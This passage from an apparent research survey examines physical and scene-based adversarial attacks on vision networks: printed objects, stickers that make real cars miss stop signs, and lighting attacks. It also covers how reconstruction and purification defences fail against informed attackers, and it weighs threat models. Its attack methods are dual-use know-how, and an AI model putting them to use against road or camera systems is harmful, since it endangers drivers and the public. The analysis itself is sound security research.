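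Changing the renderer can lower an attack's success rate more than manufacturing the object does. The objects that Huang and colleagues made for ResNet-101 succeeded in 89.0% of images from the renderer used to design them, 83.9% in Blender and 60.7% in MeshLab, another graphics program. The 28-point drop in MeshLab is large, although the team sees no significant loss. Printed versions of such objects averaged 83% in front of a real camera. Xiao and colleagues' altered meshes also transferred poorly, rarely producing the intended label in a second renderer. Testing an attack in several renderers is therefore useful, but it can't replace photographing the real object.

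### Shape, material and light

Huang and colleagues changed both texture and shape, but texture accounted for most of the attack's success. In simulation, changing texture alone produced the chosen label on ResNet-101 in 91.6% of images, slightly more than the 89.0% for changing both. Adding shape mainly helped the attack carry over to networks it wasn't optimised against. The objects fooled DenseNet-121, one such network, in 73% of images with texture alone and 89% with both. When the objects had to look natural, changing shape alone hardly ever produced the chosen label, though the team gives no figures. Xiao and colleagues had succeeded almost every time by changing shape in simulation, but they attacked one fixed view at a time.

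Physical attacks that use only shape exist for LiDAR, a sensor that maps its surroundings by measuring distances with laser light. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers 3D-printed obstacles to mislead LiDAR. For ordinary cameras, the same review's example of a printed object is a turtle that a network mistook for a rifle, but that attack relied on paint rather than shape.

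Adversarial shapes are harder to manufacture than adversarial paint. According to *RenderBender*, a printable mesh must be watertight, so an attacker may have to repair the surface after optimisation. The repair could remove some of the small bumps that the attack relies on. Paint has a milder version of this problem because printers have limited resolution and colour range.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, attacked traffic-sign recognition by putting fluorescent ink on a sign, where it stays invisible until someone shines ultraviolet light on it. The attack succeeded 98.31% of the time in low light. This result partly reflects the pattern of the ink, which the attacker chooses, so it doesn't show that changing a whole sign's gloss or a street lamp's brightness would work nearly as well.

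Ordinary light can help or hinder a printed attack, depending on the attack's goal. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tested printed signs by day and night at various distances and angles. At night, reflections covered parts of the patterns. An attack meant to hide a sign from the detector then succeeded less than 70% of the time at 10 to 15 metres, and one meant to make the detector mistake a sign for a specific other sign almost failed within 10 metres. But an attack meant to make the detector report a sign where there was none worked best at night.

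None of these experiments tests pixel, texture, shape and lighting attacks on the same object, network and camera. The only evidence for ranking the attacks in the physical world is therefore one comparison between a patch and a texture, and Huang and colleagues' remark that changing the shape had little effect without paint.

### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years and found that successful attacks on commercial traffic sign recognition are uncommon. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, was published at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The first tests on products had suggested that attacks on research models carry over to real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled one commercial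 recognition system in real driving, and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reported success against another vehicle.

The team chose three attacks that had already fooled unfamiliar networks in the physical world: RP2, SIB and FTE (from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*). None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three. Each attack puts a sticker pattern on a real sign to stop the car from recognising it. The team designed the patterns using two research detectors and applied the patterns to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and research detector.

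For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. The attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on all three runs and two succeeded on all three, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car.

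The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against research models that the attacks were not designed against. To find out why the attacks succeeded so much less often on the cars, Wang and colleagues printed the attacks, photographed them outdoors, and tested six research models on the photographs. The table gives the success rates.

| Attack | Original paper | Six research models, average per frame | Six research models, estimate for a whole approach | Four cars |
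|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 6.67% |

Most of the difference comes from what counts as a success. Research papers usually measure success on single frames, but a car processes many frames of a sign as it approaches. The team showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Hiding a sign from such a car therefore requires success at every moment when the car could detect and store it, while making the car detect a false sign requires only one success.

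If an approach contains $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, independently of the others, the two chances are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1 - x)^m .$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, it hides a sign at all five 3% of the time and fakes one at least once 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues use a version of this formula in which the success rate varies with distance. On research models whose details the attacker knew, RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10.0% of those taken 5 to 10 metres away. They estimated a 6.6% chance of hiding it for the whole approach. The attack tends to succeed or fail on neighbouring frames together, so multiplying the chances as if they were independent may understate its success.

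By the same calculation, SIB's attack that fakes a stop sign would succeed 64.2% of the time on unfamiliar research models, compared with 12.4% for its attack that hides one. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the low overall success rate they found may not apply to attacks that fake a sign.

Sign memory can't be the whole reason for the low rate. The one car without it resisted all six patterns used against it, and the car that both attacks fooled had it. However, even a car without sign memory would have defeated an attack if it had briefly displayed the stop sign before passing it.

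The fairest comparison leaves out speed-limit signs, because the six research models were tested only on stop signs. Two of the 12 stop-sign combinations (17%) succeeded against the cars, which is close to the 12.6% estimated for the research models. All 18 speed-limit combinations failed. On stop signs, the commercial systems may have been no harder to fool than research models scored the same way, though 12 combinations on two cars are too few to be sure.

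Three runs per combination are also too few to measure success rates precisely. An attack that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues explain that the daylight would have changed during a longer series of runs. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

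The selection of attacks, by contrast, probably raised the success rate above what a random choice of published attacks would have achieved, because all three had already worked on unfamiliar networks. But 6.67% is an average over very different cases. In stop-sign tests on one car, two of the six patterns worked on every run.

A missed detection may also not change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier tests in which attacks hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time but didn't affect a complete driving system, which also tracks objects, plans a route and controls the car. In the six successful runs against commercial cars, the stop sign didn't appear on the display. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the driver or the car would have failed to stop.

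## Whether scene reconstruction or training on rendered attacks protects a network

Most pixel patterns don't correspond to any change in a scene, and Zeng and colleagues suggest using this to defend a network. The defender estimates the scene behind an image, renders it again and classifies the new image. This should remove any pattern that no scene could produce. Another defense is to train the network on rendered attacks so that fewer of them work. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on real photographs.

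### One image through the defence

Suppose an attacker has added a faint pattern to a picture of a plain blue cap, and a network now labels it "helmet". The defender guesses the cap's surface normals, lighting and material, then uses gradients from a differentiable renderer to adjust the guess until its rendering matches the attacked picture as closely as possible. The attacker's pattern is hard to reproduce this way because it may make one pixel slightly redder and the next slightly greener, whereas tilting a matte surface under white light changes only its brightness. The closest rendering therefore keeps the cap's shading but leaves out most of the colour noise, and the network should label it "cap" again.

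How much of the pattern disappears depends on how much the defender can adjust. For small changes, the best reconstruction replaces the attacker's change $\Delta Y$ with its projection $P_S\,\Delta Y$ onto the reachable image changes $S$. If the classifier is linear with gradient $g$, a pixel attack that moves directly against $g$ keeps only the fraction

$$q = \frac{\lVert P_S\, g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

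of its effect on the score. If $g$ has no special relation to $S$, then $q$ is about two-thirds when the normals control two-thirds of the image's dimensions, and about one-third when they control only brightness. An attacker who had never heard of the defence could then defeat it by making the same pattern 1.5 or 3 times as strong. If the defender could adjust only the 27 dimensions of coloured light on a matte object, $q$ would be 0.0045% and almost nothing of the attack would remain.

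However, a reconstruction with so few settings can't reproduce most real images. If the cap has a logo, the defender must let the albedo vary from point to point to reproduce the logo. But any pixel attack can be treated as a change in albedo at each pixel, so a reconstruction that can fit any texture would copy the attack too. A single image is also ambiguous, because a dark cap under a bright lamp can look the same as a pale cap under a dim one.

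Zeng and colleagues' main evidence is their reverse test, in which only eight wrong labels remained. The search in that test began at the true scene and barely moved from it, so it doesn't show how well the defence would work for a real defender, who wouldn't know the scene. Zeng and colleagues also didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

### An attacker who knows about the reconstruction

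An informed attacker can change the scene instead of the pixels. The attacked image is then a rendering of a possible scene, so a perfect reconstruction returns the same image and the network makes the same mistake. A more accurate reconstruction therefore preserves more of the attack. The attacker doesn't need a real object, because they can render the altered scene and upload the picture.

In the capped experiment on ResNet-34, the combined attack on normals, lighting and material failed on only 12 of the 233 images, so a perfect reconstruction with the same freedom to vary them could have protected at most those 12. Limiting the reconstruction to the 14 settings of the Blender scenes might protect many more, since scene attacks rarely succeeded there. However, those attacks used a weak search, and few real images would fit so simple a scene.

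Defences that use a generative model instead of a renderer have already failed in this way. *Defense-GAN* (2018) trains a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image. For each input $x$, the defender searches for the code that makes $G(z)$ as close as possible to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$. The paper reports that this consistently protected classifiers on two standard datasets, but says that a poorly trained generator would reduce accuracy on both clean and attacked images. A scene reconstruction similarly depends on its renderer.

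*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) then showed that some images made by the generator are themselves adversarial. A perfect projection would leave them unchanged, but the actual search didn't preserve them reliably, so the researchers used a second attack, called BPDA. It runs the defence as usual but computes gradients through an approximation, often by treating the defence as if it left the image unchanged. This attack succeeded 45% of the time. The researchers also used BPDA against PixelDefend, which moves an image towards a more probable one nearby.

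Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, which they revised in 2019, finished the job by searching the latent codes directly:

$$\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\!\left[\mathcal{L}\!\left(C\!\left(G(z) + \frac{\sigma\tau}{\lVert\tau\rVert_2}\right),\, \ell\right)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2}{784} \le 0.0051 .$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is the true label, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rises as another label's score overtakes that of the true label. Averaging over the random noise $\tau$ makes the result robust to small errors in the defender's projection. Replacing the latent code with scene parameters and the generator with a renderer turns this into a physical-parameter attack.

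The table compares the accuracy that each defence was first reported to keep under attack with what remained against an informed attacker.

| Defence | Images | First reported accuracy | Accuracy against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST digits | 96% | 55% with BPDA, 3% with the latent search |

The limit in the formula is a small number because it applies to the length of the whole change divided by the number of pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it permits a root-mean-square change of about 36 levels out of 255, twice the cap that Zeng and colleagues used. Defense-GAN might keep more than 3% under a tighter limit. The limit for PixelDefend was only about 8 levels, so a loose limit can't explain that failure.

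In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi and colleagues ask whether "naturalness" is a strong defence. They describe their face-editing attack as the converse of Defense-GAN. The classifier got many of the edited faces right, even some with severe artefacts, but the best attack fooled it on 99% of images while staying within what a generator can produce. Requiring an image to look like a generator's output therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can search the generator's settings.

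### Newer purifiers and classifiers with 3D structure

Diffusion models have largely replaced older generators in this role. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats DiffPure as the standard example. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which should bring the image closer to natural ones. Attackers can break such defences by computing gradients through the whole denoising process. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes later evaluations that found the early robustness figures too high, including one that put robustness at 45.83%.

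These defences are hard to evaluate because the usual shortcuts can fail. One of them, BPDA, computes gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works much less well on diffusion purifiers because they alter even clean images considerably, which makes the gradients poor. The same would probably be true of a scene reconstruction. But *Keep It Real* (2025) cautions that a network isn't robust just because its gradients are difficult to compute, and a latent search doesn't need BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also found that purification mostly smooths an attack instead of restoring the original image.

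Simple defences look much better when the attacker doesn't know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this on images of web-shop pages shown to AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence to 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. Each result comes from only 60 pages, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

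Some recent classifiers build 3D structure into the network instead of cleaning the image first. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) represents each class as a box whose surface carries learned features. Training places the box at the object's known pose and matches its features to those that an ordinary network, such as a ResNet-50, extracts from the photograph. It builds on object volumes like those in *NOVUM* (2023), which improved accuracy by about 6% on average when objects were partly hidden and by up to 33% under natural changes such as unusual poses or weather. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) also classifies objects by comparing rendered 3D features with those of the image, and reports exceptional robustness to natural shifts.

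These gains are weak evidence that the classifiers would resist deliberate attacks. The classifiers compare a 3D model with features that an ordinary network computes from the raw image. An attacker who alters pixels could target that network and make a cap's features resemble a helmet's before the comparison takes place.

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) tested attacks on a related design, which fits a small neural network to each input and classifies the fitted weights. On pictures of clothing, accuracy was 89.1% without an attack. Under the most damaging of several attacks, it fell to 77% at a limit of 4 and 5% at a limit of 32. The fitting step reconstructs the input before classification, though it recovers an image rather than a scene, and it didn't stop the stronger attacks.

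An attacker can also target the scene estimator itself. Many current estimators use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. *DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes imperceptible but consistent changes to the input views that badly degrade the reconstruction and can use up a server's memory. It filters the images to suppress these changes. *AdvSplat* (2026) uses only queries to attack estimators that produce the scene in a single pass. It changes only the smooth, low-frequency parts of each image to keep the search manageable. An attacker could use similar methods to push a reconstruction towards the wrong scene, which would make the defence weaker than the estimate of 12 protected images implies.

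*AdvScene* (2026) gives some indirect support to the idea that scene reconstruction protects a network. It notes that standard Gaussian splatting doesn't guarantee that the fine patterns in an adversarial patch survive reconstruction, which is a drawback for researchers studying patches in reconstructed scenes but useful to a defender. Any such loss is accidental, however, and an attacker could design a coarser pattern that survives. Paint on a real object is also part of the scene, so an accurate reconstruction should preserve it. When Chen and colleagues tried common defences against their painted objects, the robot still failed on 86.6% to 87.3% of tasks, almost as often as without the defences.

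### Oranges under a projector

Training on rendered attacks doesn't require the defender to estimate a scene from each new image. Liu and colleagues trained three groups of 16-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first group was trained on the photographs alone. For the second, they added 100 renderings of oranges under random lighting, and for the third, 100 renderings under lighting chosen to fool the network. The renderings made up about 0.2% of the training data, but the team replaced them on each of the 150 passes through the data, so the networks were trained on many more than 100 kinds of lighting.

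Each adversarial rendering was made by changing the lighting until the current network made a mistake, for up to 30 steps. The networks evidently became harder to fool with rendered light as training went on. Small changes were enough early in training, but later the lighting had to change dramatically, and sometimes 30 steps weren't enough.

The team then photographed real oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks on the 500 photographs.

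| Training data | Accuracy on the photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and randomly lit renderings | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and adversarially lit renderings | 65.8% |

All three kinds of network scored about 77% on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, so the gain came with little or no loss of accuracy on those images. Testing with a camera was also valuable, because a network could learn quirks of a renderer that don't help with real objects.

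More than half of the improvement came from adding renderings of randomly lit oranges to the training data, without any adversarial search. Part of that gain may have come from the new examples of single oranges on plain backgrounds rather than from the lighting. Training on oranges rendered under ordinary light would have shown how much. The comparison between random and adversarial light is fairer because both groups of networks were trained on rendered oranges, though the two methods also changed the lighting by different amounts.

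A more serious limitation is that all the photographs show oranges, so a network that answered "orange" to every picture would score 100%. The unchanged score on CIFAR-100 rules out such a bias for ordinary images, but the networks may have learned to call any round object under strange light an orange. Photographs of lemons and tennis balls under the same projector would test this. The projected patterns also weren't designed to fool the trained networks, so the result concerns unusual lighting more than deliberate attacks.

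*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) used 12 classes of rendered objects. The strongest gradient attack, which mainly rotated the objects, lowered a VGG-16 network's accuracy from 98.6% to 48.5%. Random changes, with rotations of up to 0.75 radians (43 degrees) either way, lowered it to 58.2%. Evenly spread samples over the same range lowered accuracy even more than the gradient attack. Jain and colleagues report that training on the attacked renderings made networks more robust to every method they tried. Their result covers more classes than the orange experiment, but the images were computer-generated.

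### When adding errors to the training data doesn't help

Madan and colleagues got the opposite result on their artificial data. They trained a network on 100,000 points with 100 dimensions, added 20,000 points that it misclassified to the training set, and trained again. Their search still found an error near every correctly classified starting point. They argue that the added points came from the same distribution as the rest, so adding them just made the dataset slightly larger.

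That explanation seems incomplete. The search finds errors close to the boundary between the classes, where random points almost never fall, so 20,000 of these errors should be more informative than 20,000 random points. More likely, the region near the boundary is so large in 100 dimensions that the new points corrected only small parts of it. The team also added the errors in one batch, whereas Liu and colleagues kept making new attacks against the network as it trained. Repeating the search during training might have worked better.

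The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues counted correct answers on a fixed set of photographs, while Madan and colleagues tested whether a search could find any error near a given starting point. A network can fail that test at every starting point and still classify over 99% of random test points correctly. The networks that scored 65.8% on the oranges might also fail nearly every time if someone searched for the worst lighting.

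The training sets also had different gaps. CIFAR-100 contains few oranges under coloured patterns of light, so even 100 renderings at a time added something new. The artificial training set already covered the full range of each class but had too few points near the boundary. Lighting on a matte object also has far fewer effective dimensions than the artificial data, so fewer examples can cover it. Madan and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions as a possible remedy.

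Jalal and colleagues had some success with this approach on handwritten digits. They repeatedly searched a generator's latent codes for pairs of similar images that the classifier treated differently, then trained it on those pairs along with ordinary adversarial examples. The trained classifier was 96.26% accurate under a standard pixel attack, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method. The gain depends on having a generator that covers the real images well, and such a generator is much easier to build for digits than for street scenes.

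## Whether lower success means a smaller threat

Defences usually reduce accuracy or add computing time, so how much protection a system needs depends on how much harm attacks would do. Zeng and colleagues found that scene attacks succeed less often than pixel attacks, yet they consider them the more serious concern. Someone could also argue from the same success rates that scene attacks are the smaller threat.

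### The argument for a smaller threat

This argument goes from success rates to risk in four steps:

1. The renderer limits how an attacker can change an image by changing the scene.
2. Under the same limit on visible change, scene attacks therefore fool a network less often.
3. Real cameras, changing viewpoints and the rest of the system remove some of the remaining successes.
4. An attack that succeeds less often does less harm.

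The direct comparison supports the first two steps, although attacks that could change the surface normals succeeded almost as often as the pixel attack. Tests on printed objects and cars support the third. The fourth holds only if the attacks are otherwise alike, with the same number of people trying each, the same chance of being caught and the same harm from each success.

Having fewer options for attack may also protect a network less than the first step suggests. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer and colleagues, includes a dissenting passage by co-author Ian Goodfellow. He argues that the share of possible inputs that cause errors is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against many models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which picks out a vanishingly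 small set of images but fools most undefended networks. Similarly, one lamp position that reliably fooled a common type of camera would be dangerous even if every other position were harmless.

### The argument for a larger threat

The opposing argument accepts the lower success rate and adds four premises:

1. Changing a scene requires no access to the camera feed.
2. People who see the change have little reason to suspect an attack.
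3. The change stays in view, so it affects frame after frame.
4. The same conditions can arise by chance.

The conclusion is that scene attacks do more harm overall, even though each attempt is less likely to work.

No single team defends all of this, but Zeng and colleagues come closest. They write that scene attacks "arguably pose a more serious concern" because easy changes to real objects might make a network fail, though they acknowledge that their findings still need testing in the real world.

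Xiao and colleagues support the first premise, saying that securing the camera stops attacks on pixels. But when explaining why their own attack is more practical than the lighting attack of Liu and colleagues, they call changing the light "less realistic in open environments" than changing an object's shape or texture.

Liu and colleagues object to pixel limits but concede that they capture some real security situations. They claim that scene attacks apply more readily to the real world, which is a weaker claim than saying that scene attacks do more harm.

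The first premise matters for a system with its own camera, but not for a website that accepts uploads.

Madan and colleagues provide the main support for the fourth premise. They call errors within the training distribution highly concerning because no malicious agent has to create them. However, their search results don't measure how often such errors happen by chance. That rate is the relevant one for accidents, and it can matter even when it is tiny. If a fleet's cameras processed a billion images a day, an error that affected one image in a million would occur 1,000 times daily.

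### Opportunity, success, detection and harm

Both arguments become easier to test when risk is split into four quantities. Let $N$ be the number of attempts in a year, which depends on how many people have the opportunity. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt fools the system, $d$ the chance that someone detects a successful attack in time to prevent harm, and $h$ the average harm from a success that nobody stops. The expected harm in a year is then

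$$R = N\, s\, (1 - d)\, h .$$

The following comparison is hypothetical. The success rates, 99% for pixels and 14% for lighting, are rounded from the attacks on ResNet-34, and every other number is invented. Each year, ten people get into a camera feed and try a pixel attack, while 1,000 people try a lighting attack with a lamp. Half of the successful attacks are detected in time, and each of the others does one unit of harm. The last row changes one assumption.

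| Hypothetical attack | Attempts | Success | Not detected in time | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 10 | 99% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| Lighting | 1,000 | 14% | 50% | 1 | 70 |
| Pixels, if one break-in affects 20 cars | 10 | 99% | 50% | 20 | 99 |

In the first two rows, the attack with 14% success does 14 times as much harm as the one with 99%. It would still be the greater risk if people tried it just over seven times as often as the other. The result reverses if the intruder reaches software shared by 20 cars, as in the last row. Better detection could also reverse it. If people caught 97% of the successful lighting attacks, the expected harm from lighting would fall to about 4.

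The four quantities also affect each other. A low success rate may lead people to attempt an attack less often, because it probably won't work and each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice and catch them.

### What an attacker would choose to do

The number of attempts is the hardest of the four to estimate. Gilmer and colleagues approach it by asking what real attackers want and what limits them. They sort attacks by how freely the attacker can choose the input.

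| What the input must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|
| No visible difference from a given original | They found no compelling example |
| Same content as a given original | Pirates altering a pay-per-view boxing match to evade a copyright filter |
| Nothing that looks suspicious | A banned person disguising their face to pass a camera while guards watch |
| Certain content, but no given original | A spammer designing an advertisement to get past a filter |
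| No restriction | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A pixel budget is closest to the first row, the only row without a convincing example. Most attacks on a car's camera would belong in one of the less restricted rows. Video pirates already crop matches or film them from a television screen, which changes the pixels enormously but leaves the match watchable. The examples date from 2018, and none shows how often people try to attack road vehicles.

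Scene attacks can also look less threatening under realistic assumptions about what an attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. They similarly argue that a driver who wants to avoid a traffic fine gains little from a pattern that makes software misread the number plate, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate, or fake mud, would make it unreadable to both the software and the reviewer.

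An attack therefore adds to the risk only if it offers something that cruder methods don't. Subtlety could be such an advantage. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. A slightly altered sign, for example, might stay in place for months because passers-by are less likely to notice it than one that has been knocked over.

Pixel attacks on cars face the same objection. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tests them on small research cars and assumes that the attacker has already broken into the car's software and can alter each image just before the network receives it. But an attacker with that much access can also overwrite the steering commands, which in these tests changed the steering strongly and took almost no extra computation. Altering pixels would make sense mainly for someone who could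 reach the camera feed but not the controls, or who wanted the crash to look like a recognition error.

The number of attackers also determines which defences are worthwhile. Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by $c$ and lowers it on attacked inputs by $g$. If a fraction $q$ of inputs are attacks, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

$$q > \frac{c}{c + g}.$$

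Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defence called ALP is worthwhile only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Few road cameras are likely to face attacks that often. The defence could still be worthwhile at a lower rate if errors under attack did far more harm than ordinary errors.

### Who chooses the object

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether attackers must use an input they are given or can choose their own. The answer affects how to interpret a success rate. Zeng and colleagues' lighting attack on ResNet-34 succeeded on 33 of 233 images, or 14%. That is the share of images on which their search worked, not an attacker's chance of success on each try. Repeating the same search on one of the other 200 images would probably fail again.

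A low average success rate offers much less protection when the attacker can choose the object. An attacker who needs to fool a camera about one particular object has roughly a 14% chance that the object is suitable. But an attacker who can use any object could test all 233 in simulation and bring one of the 33 that worked. Their success rate would then depend mainly on how well the simulation predicted the real scene.

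Gilmer and colleagues describe an even simpler version, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the system gets one wrong. Every classifier with a non-zero error rate is vulnerable to it.

### A plausible change that is hard to control

A scene can be natural and still be very hard to set up. For instance, the cap that a network called a "helmet" had to be turned by about half a degree.

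How much placement error reduces an attack's success depends on how wide a range of placements the attack works in. Suppose a network fails only when an object's angle is within a particular one-degree range, and the attacker's placement is equally likely to land anywhere within a ten-degree range that includes it. One attempt in ten would work. If the same were true of three independent angles, one attempt in a thousand would work, even though the attack always worked in simulation. Attackers can search for changes that tolerate larger errors, but such changes are harder to find.

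Outdoors, sunlight and passing clouds also interfere with the light from a lamp, which supports the doubt that Xiao and colleagues raise. An attacker in a warehouse with fixed lighting would have more control. A change that nobody can control accurately is more of a concern as an accident than as an attack, and its danger depends on how often the conditions occur naturally.

### A sign seen from a moving car

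Researchers disagreed early on about whether a scene attack persists from frame to frame. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that attacks on road signs might pose little danger to self-driving cars. As a car approaches, the sign grows in the image and the viewing angle changes. They reasoned that a pattern that works at one distance will fail at others, so a simple majority vote over recent frames should still give the right answer.

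Researchers printed adversarially altered photographs of stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector recognised 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by a repeated gradient-sign attack. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a webcam recording two frames a second. In one case, the detector called an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

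These tests show that standard pixel patterns lose much of their effect when a camera moves, but not that every pattern does. In one case, patterns made against a different network, a traffic-sign classifier, worked better from further away, probably because they were coarser. At 0.5 metres they cut recognition to 70% of the rate for unaltered signs, and at 1.5 metres they cut it to 23%. None of the attacks had been designed to survive a change of view. Lu and colleagues therefore ended by asking whether anyone could make an object that fools a network from most viewpoints. If not, they thought adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

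Athalye and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in the same month, cited that result and built such objects by optimising a texture over many simulated views. They 3D-printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, then took 100 photographs of each.

| Printed object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
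| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised the unaltered prints every time. The answer is therefore yes, at least for two objects and one known classifier. But Athalye and colleagues tested photographs taken by hand, not a detector in a moving car. They also varied the angle far more than the distance. In the simulated views they used for the printed objects, the largest camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. A sign's apparent size grows ninefold as a car approaches it from 45 metres to 5 metres. Their claim to have shown "conclusively" that adversarial examples are a practical concern for real-world systems therefore goes beyond the experiment.

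In December of the same year, three of the four people who had asked the question partly answered it in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They reported patterns that fooled two standard detectors across video sequences, and physical objects that also fooled them. The patterns had to be large, so an attacker who wants a persistent effect may have to accept a more visible change.

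### A visible change that nobody questions

A visible attack can still be hard to detect, because detection depends on people recognising the change as a threat and acting on it. Drivers pass muddy number plates and stickers on signs every day without reporting them.

In the tests on research cars, false lane lines projected onto the track made the cars steer off course, while their processing time and frame rate showed little sign of trouble. *Experimental Evaluation* describes the lines as convincing to human observers too, so they could be a good example of a visible change that nobody questions. But the cars moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second under controlled lighting. On a public road, someone might notice the projector even if the lines looked real.

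Nobody in a car normally looks at the images the network receives, so hiding a pixel attack from human eyes may achieve very little. Hiding it from software matters a great deal. A pixel attack that took several gradient steps per image slowed the research cars' processing and lowered the frame rate, which a monitoring program could notice. The perceptibility measure $p$ doesn't capture detection by people or by software.

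Xiao and colleagues suggest that adding a pattern to a plain object may raise the chance of detection, which would favour attacks that change shape or light instead. This is plausible, but their test asked people only to name the objects. To estimate $d$, researchers would have to leave altered objects in ordinary places and record whether anyone reported or removed them.

### From a wrong frame to a wrong action

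A car may still behave correctly even when its network makes an error that nobody notices. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much harm recognition errors cause in a full driving system. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and recorded how often four detectors found each sign at each distance. They then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking.

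The most effective attack hid the stop sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over all distances. Yet none of the five attacks made the car run the sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour in conditions where it stopped for an unaltered one. By the time the car had to brake, it had already detected the sign and was tracking it.

The 71.2% also includes many frames in which the detector, YOLOv2, would have missed an unaltered stop sign. It never found one beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

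A single wrong frame makes no difference in this design. One of the tracking settings, taken from Baidu's Apollo driving software, starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign in half of all frames, independently, the chance that a given run of six frames all miss it is 1.6%. If it hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance is 53%. The simulation also treated misses as independent, which may understate how often a car would lose track of a sign.

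Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the driving system. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s_p = Lf/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. At a constant speed $v$ and $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames in which the sign has roughly that size is proportional to

$$\frac{\eta L f}{v\, s_p^2}.$$

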